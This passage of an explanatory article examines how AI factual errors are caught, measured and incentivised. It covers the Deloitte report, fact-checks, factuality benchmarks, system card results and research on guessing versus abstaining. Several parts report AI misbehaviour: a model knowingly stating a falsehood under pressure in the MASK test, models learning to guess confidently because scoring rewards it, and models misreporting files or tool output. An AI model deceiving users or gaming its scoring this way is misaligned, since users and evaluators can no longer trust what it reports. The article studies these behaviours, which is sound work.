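Once the errors were known, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to do a full check of all references and citations, which a buyer might assume had already happened, and to give a personal assurance that someone would verify the final version before delivery.

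The revised report dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Rudge was not satisfied, and NDTV quotes him as saying that Deloitte had replaced each fake reference with five, six or more new ones. That suggests that at least some of the original statements were never based on a particular source. Checking that each reference exists would not reveal this problem, so a reviewer would have to ask where each statement came from.

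### Do published corrections reach the models?

A published fact-check can outlast the original argument. In principle, it can also improve later chatbot answers, if a model finds it in a web search or a newer model is trained on it. If this worked reliably, one correction could prevent thousands of errors in private chatbot conversations that no fact-checker would ever see.

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published an analysis of what chatbots said about fake content and false claims before and after its fact-checks appeared. It recorded 39 major errors over five months. Several models gave misinformation even after the fact-checks were online, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

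The effect of the corrections is harder to establish. Chatbots can change their answers from one day to the next, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly half the time, at random, and someone asks it once before a fact-check and once after, it will switch from wrong to right a quarter of the time even if the fact-check has no effect. News reports on the same story may also appear in between and change the answer. A firmer test would involve asking each question many times and comparing the results with those for similar claims that nobody had checked.

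Earlier cases point to two obstacles. One is that the system doesn't find or use the correction. In August 2025, Full Fact used Google Lens to search for stills from misleading videos it had already checked, including some about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Google's AI overviews still gave false or misleading descriptions.

The other obstacle is that the system can find the correction but misread it. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that the voice assistant repeated claims that fact-checkers had debunked and named the fact-checkers as the source. A fact-check has to state the false claim to reject it, and software can extract the wrong sentence. Many fact-checkers therefore add a machine-readable label, in the ClaimReview format, that separates the claim from the verdict.

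Amazon fixed the errors that Full Fact reported, but new questions produced new errors. Fixing reported errors is a poor way to repair a system that can answer almost any question. Models do much better when a developer gives them the right fact-check directly, as DeVerna and colleagues did with PolitiFact's summaries. Only the companies that run the chatbots can make sure the models use the corrections that fact-checkers write.

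### What a human check needs

Human checking works when the reviewer has expertise, time, access to sources and the authority to reject an answer. The physicians in the first stage of Nolla's pilot come closest to having all four, if their caseload is reasonable. In the second stage, they can no longer stop a prescription before it goes out. Full Fact has expertise and sources but can't correct a chatbot's answer. An ordinary user can reject any answer but often has no basis for doing so.

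People who have the skill, sources and authority to check a claim may still not do it. Most lawyers who file invented cases have all three, and the check takes little time, but they skip it. An organisation can make the check harder to skip by asking reviewers to record the source that supports each important claim instead of ticking a box marked "reviewed".

An organization can also measure whether its reviewers are checking. Suppose 5% of answers contain an error and an attentive reviewer catches 80% of them. That reviewer would reject about four answers in every 100, and would approve 100 in a row less than 2% of the time. A long run of approvals therefore means that the AI is much better than expected or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display to see who notices. An organization could test its reviewers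 the same way by planting known errors among the AI's answers, as long as someone removes them before they reach a user.

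## What do factual accuracy tests before release measure?

Software and human reviewers can check an answer only after a model has written it. Testing a model before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, can find faults earlier, when a developer can fix them once for every user. In most factual tests, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a grader compares its answers with reference answers.

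### How a factual test is built

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes a question about the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this question to illustrate the test's four grades. The reference answer, "24.8", is correct. "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

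A software agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It then revised or removed the faulty ones. For example, many cases fit a draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the agent added the court (the Privy Council) and the year (2020). It removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because that question tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

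Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test difficult. Test designers often do this because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them. But a model's score on such a test doesn't show how often it would answer ordinary questions correctly.

The instructions affect the result too. In AA-Omniscience, the model has no access to search, and its prompt includes an instruction to answer only if it is confident. The same model would probably decline to answer less often without that instruction.

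The grader is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models. Grading is fairly easy here because both the answer and the reference are short.

Finally, the designers choose a metric, the formula that turns thousands of grades into a score. The choice can change which model comes first.

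### From common misconceptions to professional work

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, an early test with 817 questions that invite a popular but false answer, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly. Declining to answer counted as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. The researchers therefore also measured how informative the answers were.

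OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) tests memory for obscure facts. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer, and its designers kept only questions that an OpenAI model had got wrong at least once. GPT-4o answered about 38% correctly. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for that model. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's test results, safeguards and known limitations.)

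Short questions are easy to grade, but they test for only one kind of false output, wrong or invented facts. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, also from 2024, tests whether a model misreports a document it has been given. The model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarise part of it. AI graders first reject answers that don't address the request, so a model can't pass by writing one safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer. A later set of FACTS tests added questions that a model must answer from memory, with a search engine or from an image.

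For long answers on open subjects, developers can use automated fact-checkers such as FActScore and SAFE, but these don't detect important omissions. OpenAI's HealthBench checks for them with rubrics, which list what a good answer should include or avoid. Physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations. For the question about isotretinoin and pregnancy, a rubric could award points for advising the woman to stop the drug at once, which GPT-4o's answer did not clearly do. HealthBench Professional applies the method to questions that clinicians ask in their work.

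A rubric score combines factual accuracy with other qualities, such as whether the answer refers an emergency to a hospital. Longer answers also tend to score higher, because they have more chances to make the points on the rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and answers under 2,000 gain points at the same rate. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 fell behind, with 50.9 to GPT-5's 57.7.

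### AA-Omniscience and its three metrics

No current factual test shows the effect of the metric better than AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is an updated version from which the company removed questions that had become too easy. It reports three numbers for each model. If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions the model did not attempt, then

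- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels out a right one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

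Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Versions of Fable 5.2 had the top three net scores (67, 65 and 64), so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%. The Gemini models therefore got at most about 65% of the questions right and between 1% and 4% wrong.

The table compares these results with those of two models from the test's launch in November 2025. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

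| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4, at its highest possible accuracy | 65 | 1 | 34 | 64 | 4% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025, original questions) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (2025, original questions) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

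Both Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 can reasonably be called the most reliable. Fable 5.2 answers more of these questions correctly than any other model, while Gemini 4 gives far fewer wrong answers but more often gives no answer. A lawyer who looks up every case anyway may prefer Fable 5.2, whereas a patient with no way to check may be better off with Gemini 4. The net score favours Fable 5.2 partly because it subtracts no more for a wrong answer than it adds for a right one, and a heavier penalty could reverse the order.

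The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of only the questions a model can't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus, on a harder set of questions, but its rate is higher because there are so few questions it can't answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which in June 2026 came first on the net score but 15th on avoiding hallucinations.

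A very small model can do well on the hallucination rate by declining to answer questions. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as the best, at 1%. The net score has a milder form of this weakness. At launch, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. That mattered little because every model in the study attempted at least 42% of the questions, and a score of zero is now far behind the leaders.

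Someone reading a model's answer may care most about the share of its answers that are wrong, which none of the three metrics measures. Leaving out partially correct answers, about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong (12 out of 91), so its hallucination rate of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of its answers are false. For a Gemini 4 model with 65% accuracy, the share of wrong answers would be about 2%, or higher if its accuracy were lower.

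Published questions can end up in a model's training text, which would inflate its score. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. It then compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions in version 1.1. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991, so publishing the questions does not seem to have inflated scores much.

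The test covers a wide range of topics, but fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first became available in 2025, so it did little to test whether models' information was out of date. It also measures only what models can recall, while many chatbots can search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters for search because a model has to interpret an acronym, for instance, to search for it efficiently. Even so, a model that recalls less but searches well could give more accurate answers in use than its score implies.

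### Errors per claim and errors per answer

In AA-Omniscience, each answer contains one claim. Longer answers contain many, so developers can report either the share of claims that are false (the claim-level error rate) or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim (the response-level error rate).

If each of an answer's n claims has a probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

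1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with 20 claims and a 2% error rate per claim has a 33% chance of containing an error. If a newer model halves the error rate to 1% but writes 40 claims, the chance is still 33%. Halving the error rate per claim is a real improvement, but it would not appear in a test that measures the share of answers containing an error.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

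The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it implies that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these difficult conversations, because 23% more than 81% is about 100%. If OpenAI instead means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, a modest increase in length would be enough to explain why the share of answers containing an error fell by only 3%. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer and 5% of them were false, so that 64% of its answers contained an error. If GPT-5.5's share of false claims were 23% lower but it made about 25 claims per answer, the share of its answers containing an error would be only 3% lower.

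Real errors are not independent but often come in runs, as with Solberg's birth year and age. If false claims always came in groups of four, an answer with 20 claims and a 2% claim-level rate would have only about a 10% chance of containing an error, instead of 33%. Figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, as AIgazine reports them, allow a rough check:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error | Independent claims per response that would link the two |
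|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 7 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. Detailed answers often make far more than seven claims, as the biographies in the FActScore study did. So either the errors cluster in some answers, or many of the false claims were too minor to count as major errors, or most of the answers were short. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long the answers are and how their errors are distributed.

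Which rate is more useful depends on the purpose. A user who wants one date from a long answer cares about the chance that this date is wrong, so the claim-level rate is the better guide. Someone who submits a whole report, as Deloitte did, needs every reference in it to be real. The response-level rate is more useful in that case, although it counts an answer with one error the same as an answer that is mostly invented.

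Some tests of professional work give a response no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test by the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three AI graders mark each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This rule avoids treating a trivial slip like an invented case, but the graders have to decide what is material.

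### What OpenAI tests in GPT-6 Astra

The main factuality test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measures whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains are largest when the models respond very quickly, with little or no reasoning.

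OpenAI warns against reading the results as the rate of hallucinations in everyday use. It chose these conversations because they are especially prone to hallucination, and it expects everyday error rates to be much lower.

The selection also affects the comparison between the two models. The conversations contain mistakes that earlier models made, so they are unlikely to include any new kind of mistake that only Astra makes. A newer model could therefore do better on this test without being more accurate overall. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A wrong rule about airline refunds, which looks plausible to most passengers, is less likely to enter the test than a wrong fact about a user's own employer.

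These two metrics don't include a claim-level rate, which OpenAI did report for GPT-5.5. Without that rate or the number of claims per response, readers can't tell how much of Astra's improvement comes from more accurate claims and how much from shorter answers. The metrics also don't show how often Astra declined to answer, which would reduce errors too.

In another test in the card, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The test is useful because a user who believes an answer came from a search may trust it more.

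The card also includes health results, which OpenAI had to correct. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publication, it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. The card doesn't show the old scores beside the new ones, so the size of the mistake isn't clear from it. These are the corrected scores, adjusted for length:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
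|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (points physicians agree on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Astra improved most on HealthBench Professional, and its answers there were slightly shorter than Sol's, so the gain doesn't come from writing more. On the original HealthBench, it scored less than a point above GPT-5's adjusted score of 57.7. OpenAI believes the original test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning that flaws in the test now hide most real differences between them. It finds HealthBench Professional much better at predicting results on its other tests. A flat HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that health answers have stopped improving. Astra's score of 64.7 is a share of rubric points, corrected for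 length, and not the percentage of its medical claims that are true.

### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested for factual hallucinations using the public questions from AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. This was slightly below the older Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

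The breakdown is more informative than the net score. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so it would look better if judged only on accuracy and worse if judged only on the number of wrong answers. Anthropic published the results for right, wrong and declined answers, so readers can decide which change matters more to them.

Anthropic also tests whether a model stands by its own answers. MASK first establishes a model's answer to a question, then uses pressure from a user or a developer's instructions to get the model to contradict it. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was honest less often than other recent Claude models. For example, when the instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though its written reasoning had identified the claim as false. A test of factual recall would not detect this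 error, just as it would not detect the switch from Canberra to Sydney.

A third test measures invented inputs, where a model misrepresents a file, the output of a tool or an earlier message from the user. Other AI models held simulated conversations with Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 investigations, and graders checked for these errors. Mythos 5.1 made them significantly less often than previous models, although it was no better on net at recalling facts. A single figure for "hallucination" would have hidden this difference.

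The tests can change from one card to the next. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview also covered questions with false premises and questions in 12 languages. The multilingual questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. The honesty section of the September card reports neither test, so it doesn't show whether those results improved.

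The two companies' main factuality results can't be compared because they come from different tests. OpenAI's flagged conversations are closer to what people ask a chatbot, but they are private, so outsiders can't rerun the test. Anyone can put Anthropic's public questions to another model, but these are less typical of what users ask, and one is about the heat content of coal coke. Both companies also report HealthBench and HealthBench Professional scores, which can be compared fairly only if the companies use the same grader and the same adjustment for length.

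A factuality score also applies to only one version of a model at one setting, and new versions arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), about ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. Someone using a product called simply "Claude" or "ChatGPT" may not know which version wrote the answer.

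## Does scoring by accuracy teach models to guess?

AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer, but on most tests a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that this is why chatbots still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. They made the argument in a September 2025 preprint and then in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

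### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.
2. Under that rule, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Developers optimise their models for those tests.
4. Models therefore learn to guess.

To check the first premise, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software repair passes a set of checks. The exception, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a "fair" response that contains a hallucination. The sample is small and the survey dates from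 2025, but the pattern is clear.

Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right, so it scores 76 and would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though it gives 24 wrong answers.

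The reward for guessing varies a lot between tests. A blind guess earns an average of a quarter of a point on a question with four options, but less than 0.003 points on a question about someone's birthday. Accuracy scoring therefore encourages guessing least on arbitrary facts, where pretraining already makes errors likely. AI graders can increase the reward for guessing because they sometimes mark wrong guesses as correct.

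Better models and web search don't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and that a model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails.

They also doubt that extra hallucination tests would be enough. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", one test can help correct the habit, since dropping the word doesn't affect other scores. But when a model abstains more to do better on a hallucination test, its scores fall on nearly every other test.

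### A stated penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = [q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t] / (1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

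This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the stated threshold. For a model that is 60% confident, the results are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

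The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when q exceeds t. Some human exams use one of these scoring methods, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

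Kalai and colleagues want designers of mainstream tests such as SWE-bench to state the threshold in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains does best under a heavy penalty for wrong answers, while one that guesses more does best under a light penalty. Stating the threshold makes it possible for one model to adapt and do best at every setting. An auditor can check whether a model adapts by running the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, at least 90% of the model's answers, excluding abstentions, should be right.

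### The experiment in *Nature*

The *Nature* article tests open rubrics on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, the experiment runs the whole test on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) under different instructions about abstaining.

The researchers also built a more cautious version of each model. It answers every question twice, then returns the first answer if it judges that the two agree and "I don't know" if it doesn't. The lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues report that this filter reduced both hallucinations and accuracy. The filtered models scored worse than the originals when no reward for abstaining was stated, but better with the open rubric.

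The ranking can reverse when wrong answers are penalized. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and the filter withholds 10 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the score rises from 20 (60 − 40) to 35 (50 − 15). Only 29% of the withheld answers were right, so the filter raises the score at any threshold above 0.29.

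The reversal follows from arithmetic whenever a filter removes enough wrong answers for each right one it removes. The models' reaction to the instructions is more informative. All four abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. This shows that current models can respond to a stated rubric, but their abstention rates could still be far from the ones that would score best under it. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models under open rubrics.

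### What prompts cost in right answers

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured how many right answers models withhold under such prompts. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was right.

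GPT-5 mini gave these results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Filter on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

I-CALM withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The plain instruction prevented more errors but also withheld about half the right answers. Under that instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 2 questions in 1,000. Showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, but worse for the other two models in the comparison.

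I-CALM gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 70%. Only about 65% of the answers GPT-5 mini chose to give were right, so it was still answering too often.

In a separate comparison of payoffs, Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, but the error rate among the answers GPT-5 mini gave stayed at about 42%. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%, but the best strategy would then have been to abstain on every question. GPT-5 mini evidently responded to the prompt's emphasis without working out the best strategy from the payoffs. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity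 to wording in GPT-OSS-20B, which made fewer confident errors when the prompt praised caution and gave riskier answers when it praised competence.

An open rubric also states the threshold, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. That may not be enough for a model without special training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a threshold of 65% or 85% with each trivia question. The model still answered 79% of the questions, and the grader marked 43% of those answers wrong. The true error rate was lower, because the grader required exact matches and rejected some valid answers.

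### Training with and without penalties

Training experiments provide the best evidence that models learn to guess when only accuracy counts. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Its accuracy improved, but it stopped abstaining altogether. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues trained copies of three models either with this reward or with a penalty tied to a stated threshold, then scored all the copies with penalties. For every model and on both sets of questions, the copies trained with penalties scored higher, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Some advantage was to be expected, since the test used the same kind of scoring as the penalty training.

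*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model can't choose between guessing and abstaining, because it must always produce a next word. But "I don't know" is also a series of words, and training can make a model more or less likely to produce it. It is harder to make that response likely only when the model's answer would be wrong.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from up to 67.5% to about 49%. With the same reward, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question. The training didn't reduce hallucinations on open-ended questions, mainly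 because the models rarely produced "I don't know" and so were rarely rewarded for it.

*KARL* offers an explanation for the opposite failure, in which a model abstains too much. The training method samples a set of responses to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Early in training, many of these sets contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining is then the best response available, so the model learns to abstain before it has found the right answers.

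Training can even make a model stop answering questions it can get right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 test questions of the easy kind, the model's typical probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. The average reward meanwhile rose towards zero, so a developer tracking only that number would have seen an improvement.

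The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the effect of those questions on the reward, the model kept answering the easy ones. A safer method was to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for both accuracy and calibrated confidence, and apply a threshold only afterwards. With this method, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

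### Can one model follow any threshold?

Kalai and colleagues' approach requires a model that adjusts to whatever threshold the prompt states. A model trained to do this in 2025 failed, abstaining about equally often at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to a common step in reinforcement learning. In this step, the training program subtracts the average reward for a group of sampled answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

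Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are +1 and −1, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are also +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are +1 and −9, their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a threshold of 50% and one of 90%. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve that difference, and such groups were rare.

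The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties don't dominate, without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. If these averages pool all the questions, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones per 100 questions at the higher threshold.

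This is real progress, but 81% accuracy falls short of the requested 90%. RLEC also works much better in mathematics than on obscure facts. On easy mathematics problems, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model met every threshold. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, and it would have scored higher by never answering. He and colleagues say errors on such questions more often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less for the model to distinguish.

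A separate program can also decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained one to judge Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. The filter showed answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The program showed answers to 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, the program again beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains. Changing how the model itself was trained with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. A method that works on one set of questions can therefore fail on another, which matters for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

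### Do developers optimise for accuracy?

The third premise has the least direct support. The survey of ten benchmarks shows how tests score answers, but it doesn't show how companies train their models. A good accuracy score is useful publicity, so companies have a motive to raise it. How much this affects their training is unclear from outside the companies.

Scoring by accuracy can also encourage guessing during training, even without a leaderboard. In a common method for improving reasoning, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Used alone, this reward directly favours guessing, as in *KARL*. Changing the public tests would not fix this unless developers also changed their training.

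Companies can evidently build cautious models even though most tests still reward guessing. Google and Anthropic face the same public tests, yet the Gemini 4 models guess far less on AA-Omniscience than Claude Fable 5.2 does.

Scoring also can't explain every confident error. If a model gives the same wrong birth year every time with 95% confidence, answering still looks worthwhile under a rule that rewards answers only above 90% confidence. Penalties discourage guessing when a model is unsure, but they do little about errors it makes with high confidence. The evidence supports the claim that accuracy scoring encourages guessing, but it doesn't establish how many of today's errors result from it.

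### Which threshold, and would users accept it?

The right confidence threshold depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out in their notes that a wrong birthday is often harmless, but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment. The question is the same in both cases, so a test designer can't set the right penalty from the question alone. A fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers also rewards guessing, on average, whenever a model is more than 50% confident, which is too low a standard for many medical questions.

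Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally match real harm, but they consider this impractical. They propose stating the threshold even if it is somewhat arbitrary or random, because a model that follows any stated threshold can follow the one a hospital chooses. RLEC suggests that this is feasible, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and most chatbot users won't choose one.

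Whether users would accept more abstention is an open question. In the I-CALM experiment, GPT-5 mini left 44 of 100 questions unanswered, though the rate in ordinary use could be much lower because everyday questions are often easier than PopQA's. None of the experiments with prompts and training measured whether people would keep using a chatbot that declined to answer so often. A company might reasonably fear losing users to a competitor whose chatbot always answers.

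A model can express doubt without refusing to help. It can ask what the user means, leave out a doubtful detail or say that a birthday falls "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date. An open rubric with only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") doesn't capture these responses well. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that three categories are at least better than two.

At least one developer, Anthropic, now reports a score from AA-Omniscience, a separate factual test with a penalty of 1 for errors. But Kalai and colleagues expected other scores to outweigh this kind of addition. OpenAI's main factuality test for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite weakness, because a model could improve its result by answering less.

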